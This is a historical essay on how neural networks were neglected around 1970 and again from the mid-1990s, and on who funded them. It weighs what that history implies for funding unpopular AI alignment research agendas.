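# The neglect and revival of neural networks as an argument for funding unfashionable research

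## Neural networks, symbolic AI and the argument drawn from their history

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units and learns from examples by changing the strengths of the connections. Nearly all the leading AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks. For much of the history of AI, though, most researchers thought the approach unpromising. They largely gave up on it around 1970, came back to it in the 1980s, and drifted away again from the mid-1990s. A few groups kept working on neural networks throughout, and since 2012 their approach has dominated AI. Many people conclude from this history that research funders should protect some approaches that the majority has given up on. Some apply this lesson to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend.

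### How a neural network computes and learns

The basic unit dates from 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of a nerve cell. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, a history of the quarrel between the two main schools of AI, describe what this artificial neuron does. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and fires if the sum passes a threshold. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ, and a constant b that sets the threshold:

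output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b > 0, and 0 otherwise

A neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, might have both weights at 1 and b at −1.5. It fires only when both inputs are 1, since 1 + 1 − 1.5 is above zero and 1 + 0 − 1.5 is not. If b is −0.5 instead, the same neuron fires when either input is 1. Changing one number changes what the neuron does without changing its wiring, which is why a machine can learn by adjusting numbers.

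A layer is a row of neurons that all receive the same inputs, each with its own weights, and pass their outputs to the next row. Layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers, and "deep learning" usually means work with networks that have many of them. The Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it had one layer of adjustable weights feeding a threshold. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the machine he built had 400 light sensors, about 1,000 neurons and a single output. Its weights were electrical resistances that small motors adjusted as the machine learned.

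Training sets the weights. The program takes an example with a known answer, compares its own output with that answer, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next example. Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, gives the rule for ADALINE, a one-neuron machine that Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford built in the same period. The rule squares the difference between the weighted sum and the correct answer, then moves each weight in the direction that makes the square smaller. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) mentions another rule, which strengthens the connection between two units when both have high values at the same time.

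A single layer is easy to train because each weight acts directly on the output. If the output is too low, the program raises the weights on the active inputs. In a network with several layers, a weight in an early layer is much harder to correct because it affects the output only through the layers after it. Widrow, whom Liu quotes, recalled that his group tried but failed to find a rule for adapting two layers at once.

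Backpropagation solved this problem. The program runs an example forward through the network and measures the error at the output. Then it works backwards one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus to compute how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Finally, it moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The method needs neurons whose output rises gradually as the weighted sum grows. With the hard threshold in the formula above, a slight change to a weight usually has no effect on the output, so the calculation can't show which way to move the weight.

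Several people found backpropagation independently. According to Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024), the version David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published in *Nature* in 1986 caught on because they showed what networks trained this way could do. Rumelhart's networks at the time were tiny, with few inputs and one hidden layer.

### Symbolic AI, and one task done both ways

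The rival programme, symbolic AI, builds intelligence from explicit symbols and hand-written rules. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI*, put the contrast in terms of what each side takes intelligence to be. For the symbolic side the essence is step-by-step reasoning, which programmers supply as rules of inference. For the other side, whose programme goes by the name of connectionism, it is learning from data how to represent the world. (All three are leading connectionists, but the description is a standard one.)

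To read a handwritten digit, a symbolic programmer would first choose a vocabulary, such as loops, straight strokes and junctions, and then write rules in it: IF there is a closed loop at the top AND a stroke runs down from its right side, THEN the digit is a 9. The programmer would also have to write procedures to find the loops and strokes among the pixels, and add another rule for a 9 whose loop does not quite close. Such rules worked best where specialists could say what they knew. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infectious blood diseases, had about 600 IF–THEN rules and a separate "inference engine" that determined when and how to apply them.

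In 2003, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt used a neural network for the same task in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*. They trained it on 50,000 correctly labelled images of single digits. Two layers scanned the image for small patterns, a third layer of 100 neurons combined the results, and ten outputs represented the ten digits. Nobody programmed a definition of a loop into the network. After training, the units of the first layer looked like detectors of edges, ink and intersections. The network misread 0.4% of the test images, the lowest rate the three researchers knew of.

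Simard and colleagues used human knowledge in another way, by choosing a network layout that suits images and enlarging the training set with artificially distorted digits that imitate the wobble of a hand.

The two methods also store knowledge differently. Anyone can read MYCIN's rules one by one. In a trained network, knowledge is spread over thousands or millions of weights, and often no single neuron represents anything a person could name. In the early 1980s, Hinton urged his colleagues to adopt this design, proposing that a network should represent a letter or a word only as a pattern of activity across many neurons.

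Engineers can combine neural networks and symbolic AI, and IEEE Spectrum describes a robot hand from OpenAI that used both to solve a Rubik's cube. But for decades researchers treated the two approaches as mutually exclusive and competed, with some bitterness, for the same funding.

### Two periods of neglect

For the funding argument, neglect means a large fall in an approach's share of money, researchers and publications, not its disappearance. Neural networks were neglected in this sense twice.

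The earlier period of neglect ran from about 1970 into the early 1980s, when symbolic AI was dominant. Cardon and colleagues report that between 1964 and 1974 a small circle of symbolic researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research money that the US Air Force and the defence research agency ARPA gave out. By their count, symbolic work was also cited more than connectionist work from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s. According to computer science lore, as repeated by MIT News, the book *Perceptrons* killed off neural network research in 1969. In it, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved limits on what the simplest perceptrons can compute.

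The later period began in roughly the mid-1990s. Simard and colleagues wrote in 2003 that neural networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had fallen out of favour over the previous five years. They recalled that in 2000 the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, one of the main meetings in the field, had pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Titles that mentioned support vector machines, Bayesian networks or variational methods did better. All three are statistical techniques for learning from data, so this time neural networks were losing ground to other kinds of machine learning. The citation count of Cardon and colleagues does not show this decline, because it compares connectionist work only with symbolic work, which neural networks led by a wide margin from the mid-1990s. Sources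 also differ on when the decline began. Simard and colleagues' wording suggests the late 1990s, and MIT News puts it in the 2000s.

Work on neural networks continued during both declines. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) appeared in the middle of the second. It presented networks that read handwritten characters with very little hand-designed preparation of the images. American banks were using similar networks to process cheques at the time.

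The two periods of neglect also differ from the "AI winters", when funders lost patience with AI as a whole. The winter of the 1970s affected symbolic projects too. The one that began in the late 1980s started with a crash in the market for rule-based expert systems, while neural networks were becoming more popular.

Historians usually describe the second period as ending in stages between 2006 and 2012. *Deep learning*, a set of lecture notes from CentraleSupélec, gives 2006 as the start of the theoretical understanding of why networks with many layers are hard to train.

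| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | The US Navy, which funds Rosenblatt's work, demonstrates an early version of the perceptron | Cardon and colleagues |
| 1969 | Minsky and Papert publish *Perceptrons* | Cardon and colleagues |
| 1980s | Neural networks revive; the *Nature* paper on backpropagation appears in 1986 | Stanford HAI |
| From the mid-1990s | Second decline, as researchers turn to other statistical methods | Simard and colleagues |
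| 2006 | Restart of work on training networks with many layers | CentraleSupélec |
| 2012 | A network from Hinton's laboratory in Toronto wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin | IEEE Spectrum |
| 2024 | John Hopfield and Hinton share the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that enabled machine learning with neural networks | Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences |

### The argument for funding minority research

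Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. A research agenda is a connected set of questions and methods based on a view of what will work. A minority agenda in alignment is one that has few researchers and little money, and that most of the field thinks is unpromising.

The argument from neural networks to alignment has five premises:

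1. The field dropped neural networks for reasons that did not settle whether they could work.
2. Neural networks survived because some funders paid for work outside the consensus.
3. That support brought their success forward.
4. Gains of this kind repay the cost of the neglected programmes that fail.
5. Alignment research is similar in the respects that matter.

Therefore funders should reserve money for minority alignment agendas.

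Few people state all of this in one place. The parts come from different people, several of them with a stake in the story.

Researchers' memories of the 1970s support the opening premise. Michael Arbib, whom Liu quotes, thought that funding priorities and departmental fashion had already moved to symbolic methods by the time Minsky and Papert's book came out. Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* quotes a different explanation, that nobody at the time could work out how to train networks with several layers. Neither explanation amounts to a proof that neural networks must fail.

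Funders like to claim that unconventional funders such as themselves kept the field alive. Sandusky (2024), writing on behalf of CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, says in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* that CIFAR supported Hinton from 1987 despite widespread scepticism, and in 2004 agreed to a new programme that he led for ten years. Brain Canada, another Canadian funder, says in *Creating computers that work like the human brain* that CIFAR "took a risk" on people who wanted to revive neural networks. Stanford HAI tells a similar story about the United States, where the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded work by Hinton, Rumelhart and James McClelland in the late 1970s and early 1980s. At that time, leading theorists held that the mind handles language by applying rules to symbols.

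The third premise is that these funders' support brought success forward by some number of years, which is a stronger claim than that it helped. Sandusky comes close to this when she writes that the consensus changed with CIFAR's support, and Brain Canada says that the programme's collaborations propelled AI research forward, but neither estimates the number of years.

To get from one success to a policy, the argument needs the fourth premise, which is about a whole portfolio of grants. A funder cannot tell beforehand which unpopular programme will succeed, so it has to pay for many. If it backs twenty at $10 million each and one succeeds, the years gained on that one must be worth more than $200 million. People who tell the story rarely do this calculation. Siegel (2015), in *How Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton revolutionized artificial intelligence*, draws the lesson that funding basic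 research is important, and Stanford HAI opens its account by remarking that agencies never know whether a grant will benefit society.

Some people extend the argument to AI alignment research. Some in the alignment community complain that the community reflects too little of the disagreement among AI experts about whether deep learning will lead to general intelligence. Hinton has asked people to compare how many researchers are improving AI systems with how many are trying to keep them from getting out of control. His comparison supports more money for safety research as a whole, but not necessarily for agendas that most safety researchers reject.

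Liu draws a different lesson from this history than the funders do, arguing that ideas are easy to come by and that people keep reinventing them until computers are powerful enough to make them work. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the phrase "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the machines of its day, which suggests a similar explanation. Liu asks what anyone could have built with backpropagation in the 1970s, given the computers of the time. On this view, neural networks would have come back once machines were fast enough, whoever had paid for the research in the meantime, and funding it would have sped up their return by close to nothing.

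## Why the field left neural networks around 1970

The best-known reason for leaving neural networks is mathematical. A single neuron cannot compute exclusive-or, the function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved far more general limits, and many accounts treat the book as decisive. If the proofs had shown that neural networks must fail, the field would have been right to leave, and the funding argument would lose its first premise.

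### The limits of a single layer

Suppose that some weights w₁ and w₂ and some constant b did make a single neuron compute exclusive-or. Each possible pair of inputs puts a condition on them:

- 0 and 0 must give 0, so b ≤ 0
- 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0
- 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0
- 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two conditions that contain ">" gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no such weights exist and training can't produce them.

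Adding a second layer solves the problem. The first layer contains the two neurons used earlier to show the effect of changing b. Neuron A (b = −0.5) fires when at least one input is 1, and neuron B (b = −1.5) fires only when both are. The second layer is a single output neuron with b = −0.5, which takes A with weight 1 and B with weight −1.

| x₁ | x₂ | A | B | A − B − 0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
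| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Specialists knew all this years before the book. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis that draws on interviews with many of the people involved, quotes a 1961 review in which J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to show how little one layer can do. Hawkins added that several layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had a general way to train the intermediate layers.

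Rosenblatt's perceptron was slightly more complex than a single neuron. Its light sensors fed a row of "association units" through fixed, usually random connections, and trainable weights connected those units to the output. The perceptron can compute exclusive-or if one association unit happens to fire only when both inputs are 1. Minsky and Papert therefore studied how much of a picture the association units need to receive. They defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of picture points that feed any one unit. A theory of perceptrons needs some limit on the units, because otherwise a single unit could compute the whole answer and the output could just pass it on.

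Their result on parity is the most extreme. Parity is whether the number of black points in a picture is odd or even, and exclusive-or is parity for two points. A perceptron can compute parity for a picture of N points only if at least one of its units takes input from all N. Suppose that no unit takes input from more than k points. Parity does not depend on where the black points lie, so one can average the perceptron's weights over every rearrangement of the picture, and the averaged perceptron still answers correctly. Its weighted sum is then a polynomial of degree at most k in m, the number of black points. The right answer flips each time m goes up by one, so the polynomial has to change sign N times between m = 0 and m = N, which requires a degree of at least N. In the machine Rosenblatt built, a unit took input from at most 40 of the 400 sensors, and parity would have needed one connected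 to all 400.

A figure is connected if all its black parts join into one piece. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron cannot tell whether a figure is connected if each unit covers only a small patch. Three long parallel lines show why. At the left end, a short stroke joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom line, and another stroke does the same at the right end. If one stroke goes up and the other down, all three lines are connected. If both go the same way, either the top or the bottom line is left separate.

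When both strokes are up, the figure is in two pieces, so the perceptron's total must be zero or less. Moving only the left stroke down connects the figure, so it must raise the total above zero, and it affects only the units near the left end. The same is true of moving only the right stroke down, which affects only the units near the right end. Moving both strokes down adds both increases, so the total is above zero and the perceptron outputs "connected" for a figure in two pieces. This is the exclusive-or contradiction again, with the two ends of the drawing as the inputs.

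A perceptron whose units each draw on a fixed number of points cannot decide whether figures are connected on grids of every size, even if those points can come from anywhere in the picture. Mycielski (1972), in a review for the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society, states the theorem that on an n by n grid the required order, meaning the largest number of points any unit draws on, grows at least in proportion to n. Minsky and Papert put it at many hundreds for a 100 by 100 grid with opposite edges joined. An ordinary serial computer can decide connectedness with a short program and very little memory.

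Minsky and Papert also made a more practical complaint in the book, that training could be too slow. Rosenblatt had shown that if suitable weights exist, his training procedure will find them after finitely many corrections. Minsky and Papert answered that a machine with finitely many settings could also find them by trying every setting, so speed is what matters. They showed that for some geometric problems, the training time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the picture.

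### The conjecture about many layers

None of these theorems rules out a network with several trainable layers. Such a network can easily compute parity by feeding each pair of inputs to a copy of the exclusive-or network above, then pairing the outputs in the same way until only one remains. For 400 inputs, this takes nine rounds and 399 copies, and no neuron has more than two inputs. The field still lacked a way for such a network to learn its own weights.

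Minsky and Papert had not proved that extending the perceptron to many layers would be fruitless. Near the end of *Perceptrons*, they wrote that they saw no reason to think its virtues would carry over, and that their "intuitive judgement" was that "the extension is sterile." They considered confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that someone might yet find a powerful learning theorem for machines with several layers.

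Readers at the time could distinguish the proofs from the guess. Mycielski, for example, praised the mathematics warmly but rejected the outlook that came with it. He pointed out that nobody had found a law, comparable to those of thermodynamics, that would prevent a large but simply describable mechanism from being as intelligent as a person.

### The groups that had already left

Lehigh University's exhibition page *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry* repeats the popular story that the book of that name drove researchers away from neural networks. Minsky encouraged this story, telling an interviewer in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared up to 1969 and that the book put a stop to them.

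The people Olazaran interviewed remembered the decline beginning before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. Widrow's group could train the first layer of a two-layer network if the second stayed fixed, but got no further. Widrow said his enthusiasm had dropped by about 1965 or 1966, while the group's learning rule for single neurons was working very well in antennas that tuned out interference. His group mostly stopped working on neural networks. Engineers at Bell Laboratories later used similar adaptive filters in modems and to cancel echoes on telephone lines. When Widrow eventually saw *Perceptrons*, he thought its theorems were correct but irrelevant, because his own networks had been much more complicated than the ones it covered.

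The group that built Minos, a neural network machine at the Stanford Research Institute, ran into the same obstacle. Charles Rosen, who led the work, told Olazaran that they never found an automatic way to train more than one layer, and that this was their most critical problem. They were also running out of money. Around 1965 or 1966 the group turned to symbolic AI, hired one of Minsky's students to teach them the programming language LISP, and proposed a mobile robot named Shakey. They took up to two years to persuade ARPA to fund the robot, partly because some people there disliked perceptrons and knew the group's background. Minsky told Olazaran that by then the perceptron project was "really dead", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the book stopped the work in 1969.

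Olazaran did his American interviews in 1989, after backpropagation had made training several layers famous as the problem that mattered, and its success may have changed how people remembered the earlier failure. But documents from the 1960s, including Hawkins's review, support the interviews. Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute wrote in a 1965 book that no efficient procedure was known for training all the layers at once. Rosenblatt's own 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to adjust the earlier connections.

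So the book came too late to drive these groups out, but Minsky had been attacking perceptrons in print and at conferences since around 1960. He had also consulted for the Stanford Research Institute, and Rosen complained that he "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business." Olazaran thinks these attacks had done a good deal of damage by the mid-1960s. They probably made it harder to raise money, though the researchers who left mostly gave their own lack of progress as the reason.

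Rosenblatt stayed in the field. In *A Note on Probabilistic Convergence in Adaptive Four-Layer Perceptrons*, a mathematical report from his programme at Cornell, Kesten (1963) analysed machines with an additional layer of association units. Rosenblatt also worked until his last years on Tobermory, a perceptron that he hoped would see, hear and speak. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

### Rosenblatt's money

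The Office of Naval Research (ONR) was Rosenblatt's main backer and perhaps his only one, according to Marshall Yovits, who handled his funding there in the early years. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, told Olazaran that in the 1960s the office had $40,000 to $50,000 to give, while ARPA could give projects hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. Rosenblatt never got money on that scale. Denicoff said this was because Rosenblatt was offering traditional science and no large practical payoff.

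By then, ARPA had already chosen which AI groups to support. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh repeats an estimate that the agency spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, most of it at MIT and Stanford. ARPA backed well-connected groups without formal competitive review. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had been on the MIT faculty, gave MIT a great deal of money and later went back there. Rosenblatt, who was pursuing a rival approach at Cornell, had no open competition to enter, though he might not have won one.

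Richard O'Brien, who headed Cornell's Division of Biological Sciences, gave a different explanation at Rosenblatt's memorial in July 1971. Only a few years earlier, he said, Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in research grants, but the money "melted like summer snow" because of the Mansfield Amendment. This clause in the Pentagon's budget for 1970 allowed military agencies to support research only if it had direct relevance to a military need.

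The sums in these accounts are hard to reconcile. At $50,000 a grant, Rosenblatt would have needed four ONR grants at once to reach even $200,000 a year. But O'Brien spoke of "agencies" and may have been counting funding for all of Rosenblatt's work, which by the mid-1960s included experiments on memory transfer in rats and a project to detect planets around other stars. Denicoff was describing ONR's typical grant, and the office may have given more around 1960, when interest in the perceptron peaked. Neither man was citing financial records. O'Brien was speaking at a memorial, and Denicoff was recalling, about two decades later, what his own agency had declined to do.

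They agree better on timing. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. The Mansfield Amendment, which had nothing to do with whether perceptrons worked, came too late to explain that, but it could well have ended the smaller grants he still had. On this reading, Rosenblatt first lost the chance to expand, when growth in American science funding was slowing anyway, and then lost most of his remaining grants around 1970.

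Politics may have hurt Rosenblatt earlier as well. Yovits recalled that Rosenblatt never got a security clearance, because he had been involved in the peace movement during the Korean War. ONR funded him anyway, so this can't be the main explanation.

### The case for leaving

Rosenblatt's critics accused him of overclaiming, and they had evidence. After ONR presented the perceptron to the press in 1958, the New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine able to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The audience had seen an IBM computer simulate a perceptron that learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of a field, and was right in 97 of 100 trials. It could not have told a square from a triangle of similar size in varying positions, because it grouped figures by how much they overlapped and not by their shape. Rosenblatt complained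 about the press coverage, but he also wrote in 1959 that he had the first machine capable of original ideas.

This is a weak reason for preferring symbolic AI, because its proponents were no more modest. Haigh quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of symbolic AI, predicting in 1960 that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to replace people in any function in an organisation.

The lack of progress is a much better reason. Minsky and Papert estimated that perhaps a hundred groups had taken up the perceptron or something like it, with generally disappointing results. The machines did well on very simple problems but got worse quickly as the problems became harder, and making them bigger or running them longer usually didn't help much. Capable people in at least three places had tried and failed to train several layers. Meanwhile, symbolic AI was producing new results. In 1963 Larry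 Roberts at MIT wrote a program that turned pictures of blocks into line drawings and matched them with stored descriptions of solid shapes, which strongly impressed the Minos group.

Rosenblatt also wanted money to build large machines, which potential funders considered the wrong request. Yovits thought a large machine would have been pointless, and Minsky said that worry about such requests was part of what prompted the book. A bigger perceptron with no way to train its inner layers would have had the same basic weakness.

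Denicoff had a more general theory that any research programme makes 80 or 90% of all the progress it will ever make within a few years, because the bright ideas come out quickly and progress is slow after that. Budgets seldom grow, so each exciting new field displaces an older one. He had lost count of the people who told him they needed only one more year or one more million dollars. A funder who ignores Denicoff's theory will end up paying for many exhausted programmes. But the theory gives funders no way to tell a programme that has run out of ideas from one that lacks a single important idea. It was wrong about neural networks, which made most of their progress decades later, though Denicoff could not have known that in 1966.

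### Block's reply and Papert's second thoughts

H. D. Block, a Cornell mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, answered the book in a 1970 review, which Olazaran quotes at length. Block mainly objected that Minsky and Papert had treated the simple perceptron as the final design, when people in the field had meant it as a temporary step. They had studied it first because it was simple, and they were more interested in machines with several layers, feedback and connections within a layer. Block wrote that the potential of those machines was "still mostly unexplored."

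He also questioned the choice of tests. People cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, and hardly anyone can tell apart the two patterns on the book's cover, one connected and one not. Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception, so a machine that failed on the same tasks as people would have suited his purpose.

The point about handholds was correct, and the theorems do not answer it. The point about human perception is less convincing. It helps someone who wants a model of the brain, but not someone who wants a useful machine, and ONR and ARPA had practical reasons to want useful machines. It is also hard to reconcile with Rosenblatt's book, which listed separating a figure from its background, a problem close to connectedness, among the most baffling obstacles to progress. Block could offer only the promise of results from several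 layers. He conceded that the work had been difficult and said that the mathematical tools for it did not yet exist.

Once neural networks were back in fashion, Papert (1988) retold the quarrel in *One AI or Many?* as the story of Snow White, with himself and Minsky as the huntsmen sent to kill her. He admits to "some hostility" and says that they were partly trying to stop money and effort going to waste. But he denies that they proved what readers thought they had. By his account, they showed serious limits in one class of networks, and more than half of the book was about surprising things that perceptrons can do. He blames the misreading on AI researchers' habit of looking for one mechanism behind all intelligence, which led them to treat evidence of what a method could not do as evidence against the whole method.

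By 1988 Papert had an obvious motive to soften the story, and his tone is very different from Minsky's boast of 1981. But he is right about the mathematics, and his admission about funding reflects badly on him. He was also still sceptical of neural networks. He noted that a new network had needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn exclusive-or, and he suspected that the revived field relied on toy problems and would scale badly. He also thought that its demonstrations could easily have run on the computers of 1970, a claim that matters for the question of hardware.

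### A decline inside a growing field

Haigh doubts that the first "AI winter", which many histories date from 1974 to 1980, took place. His evidence weakens the argument that neural networks simply shared in the troubles of AI as a whole. Membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

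Membership figures don't measure budgets, and Haigh accepts that the few famous laboratories may have suffered. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding work without a direct link to military needs, which affected symbolic AI as well. Still, the number of people interested in AI was rising quickly while neural networks were out of favour, so a general shortage of interest in AI can't account for their neglect.

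### How much of it was reasonable

Olazaran concludes that the evidence did not force the field to treat the book as a refutation of neural networks in general. But he starts from a school of sociology which holds that scientists can always read evidence in more than one way, so he would probably have said the same of almost any controversy. The mathematics supports his conclusion better. The book's theorems apply to networks with one trainable layer fed by restricted units, and its case against more complicated networks was an acknowledged hunch.

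Most individual decisions to leave were sensible. Widrow had tried for years to train several layers and had other useful work to do. The Minos group was short of money and ideas. Yovits and Denicoff had no good reason to pay for a huge machine that nobody knew how to train.

Leaving neural networks was a sensible choice for each researcher, but the evidence did not justify how little work remained once everyone had made the same choice. Researchers had known since at least 1961 that the training problem stood in the way, and the best-known critics of the approach had called it important. Working on it did not require a large computer. A grant of $50,000, the upper end of what Denicoff remembered ONR having to give, was 5% of a single million-dollar award from ARPA. For that amount, a funder could have kept a few mathematicians on the problem without significantly slowing symbolic AI.

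The opening premise of the funding argument is therefore true, but it gives the argument little support. Researchers usually leave a programme because it has stopped producing results and something else looks better, and hardly ever because somebody has proved that it cannot work. A funder in 1970 who wanted to protect every approach that researchers had dropped without such a proof would have had to protect nearly every dropped approach.

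## Where neural-network research survived, and who paid for it

The second premise of the funding argument is that neural networks survived because some funders paid for work outside the consensus. But researchers can also outlast a period of neglect without such a funder. A psychology department may employ them for reasons unrelated to AI, or a company may want a product. The argument depends on some funders having given money knowing that most experts disagreed, so it matters who paid each group and what they expected in return.

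### The 1970s

Olazaran's list of people who kept working on neural networks or related topics in the 1970s, which he calls incomplete, has twelve names. Five worked in Europe, five in the United States and two in Japan. Europe's share was much larger than in Rosenblatt's day. American researchers depended more on the opinion of a single agency, ARPA, later renamed DARPA.

Many of the researchers who kept working on neural networks moved towards neuroscience or psychology, where a network was a model of the brain and did not have to outperform a symbolic program. David Willshaw and Christoph von der Malsburg, for example, modelled how connections between two sheets of nerve cells come to form an orderly map. James Lighthill's 1973 report on British AI, which led to cuts in robotics, gave this kind of work as much attention as symbolic AI. Lighthill thought the success of such modelling would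 depend on close ties with psychology and neurobiology.

Stephen Grossberg, a mathematician, taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975 and remembers the "intellectual indifference and political hostility" of Minsky and Papert. In 1976 he published work on networks that learn to sort their inputs without anyone supplying the right answers. Teuvo Kohonen, at the Helsinki University of Technology, studied associative memory, in which a network recovers a stored pattern from part of it.

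In Japan, the mathematical engineer Shun-ichi Amari published a method for training networks with more than one layer in 1967 and a network model of memory in 1972. Kunihiko Fukushima worked in the research laboratories of NHK, the public broadcaster. His neocognitron of 1980 alternated layers that detect small features with layers that tolerate shifts in a feature's position. LeCun later used a similar arrangement in his digit-reading networks, which he trained by backpropagation.

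In the 1960s, Alexey Ivakhnenko was training networks with several layers, one layer at a time, at the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv. Each unit computes a quadratic formula from two inputs, and ordinary regression finds the coefficients. The program tries many such units, checks them on held-back data, and keeps the best. Their outputs become the inputs to the next layer, and the program stops adding layers when the error on the held-back data stops falling. In 1971 Ivakhnenko described a network with eight layers. When Widrow's and Rosen's groups gave up, they lacked a way to correct all the layers together, but another way of training several layers already existed in the Soviet Union.

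None of these researchers seems to have depended on a funder who was backing neural networks as a route to AI. Universities, an academy of sciences and a broadcaster paid their salaries. The research probably cost little, since much of it was mathematics and the rest needed only time on a shared computer.

### The repeated discovery of backpropagation

In his 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, Seppo Linnainmaa studied how the rounding error in each step of a long calculation affects the final result. He was not working on neural networks, but his method, like backpropagation, works backwards from the result and finds the effect of every step in one pass. A neural network is also a long calculation, so the same method shows how to correct every weight.

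Paul Werbos had learning machines in mind when he developed backpropagation as a doctoral student at Harvard in 1971 or 1972, according to Liu, who relies on Werbos's own recollections. He developed it as a mathematical version of Freud's theory of emotional energy. His committee was not convinced, and he went looking for a supporter. Grossberg told him that the work was either already known or wrong. Minsky objected that biologists described neurons as all-or-nothing devices, while Werbos's had smoothly varying outputs. When Werbos submitted a simpler version, the committee replied that it would work but was too trivial for a Harvard thesis. He lost his funding and lived for three months in a slum, on soybean soup and chicken-neck soup. He got his doctorate, but did not manage to publish the method outside his thesis until 1982.

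| Year | Discoverer | Where the method appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Linnainmaa | Master's thesis in Helsinki on rounding errors |
| 1974 | Werbos | Harvard doctoral thesis on prediction in the behavioural sciences |
| 1985 | David Parker | Technical report at MIT |
| 1985 | LeCun | French conference paper, with a close variant of the method |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | *Nature* |

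Engineers had also used similar calculations since about 1960 to plan the best path for an aircraft or rocket.

So many people discovered backpropagation independently that it is hard to credit any single grant with saving it. If the 1986 group had run out of money in 1984, Parker and LeCun would still have published. But the early discoveries had almost no effect on neural networks, because Linnainmaa's readers were numerical analysts and Werbos had almost no readers. Grossberg was working on neural networks himself and had suffered the same neglect, so his answer is discouraging for anyone who hopes that unfashionable researchers will recognise each other's good ideas.

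### San Diego and Caltech

The group that made backpropagation famous grew out of a psychology department. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, at the University of California, San Diego, wanted to explain why people recognise a letter faster inside a word than in a random string. The symbolic models of the time could not explain this, because they identified each letter separately before considering the word. In Rumelhart and McClelland's network, units for letters activate units for words, which then activate the units for their letters, so the neighbouring letters make a partly hidden letter easier to recognise.

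This work won a Golden Goose Award, an American prize for federally funded research with unexpected benefits, in 2024. According to the award's account, Rumelhart and McClelland each had a National Science Foundation grant in the late 1970s. Their senior colleague Donald Norman got money from the Sloan Foundation, a private charity, to bring together young scientists from several fields. One of them was Hinton, who had dropped out of academia after his doctorate. San Diego rejected his application at first, then called with an offer two hours after he had accepted another job. In the mid to late 1980s the group had support from ONR and a private foundation, very probably the System Development Foundation, which the 1986 *Nature* paper acknowledges alongside ONR.

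The federal grants went against the prevailing view in psychology, but they were not intended to support a neglected approach to AI. McClelland's grants paid for research on perception, and he told Stanford HAI that he "was never thinking about building an AI".

Backpropagation was not even the group's favourite method. Liu quotes Hinton recalling that he first explained to Rumelhart why it would not work. One objection was that training would get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change can improve although a better setting exists elsewhere. Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off at random with probabilities that depend on their inputs, and he gave up co-editing the group's book to work on it. He tried backpropagation only after Boltzmann machines had failed in practice. If a funder had asked him in 1983 which method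 to support, he would probably have given the wrong answer, which is a reason to fund people and let them change their minds.

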